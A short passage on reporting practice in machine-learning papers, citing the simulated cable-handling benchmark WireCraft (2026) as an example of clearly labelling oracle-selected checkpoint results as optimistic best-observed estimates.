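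A paper that has only oracle results can still label them properly. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, kept the three checkpoints of each policy with which the robot reached the target most often in the evaluation rollouts. It describes the figures as "an optimistic, best-observed estimate" and warns readers not to treat them as results of validation-based selection.
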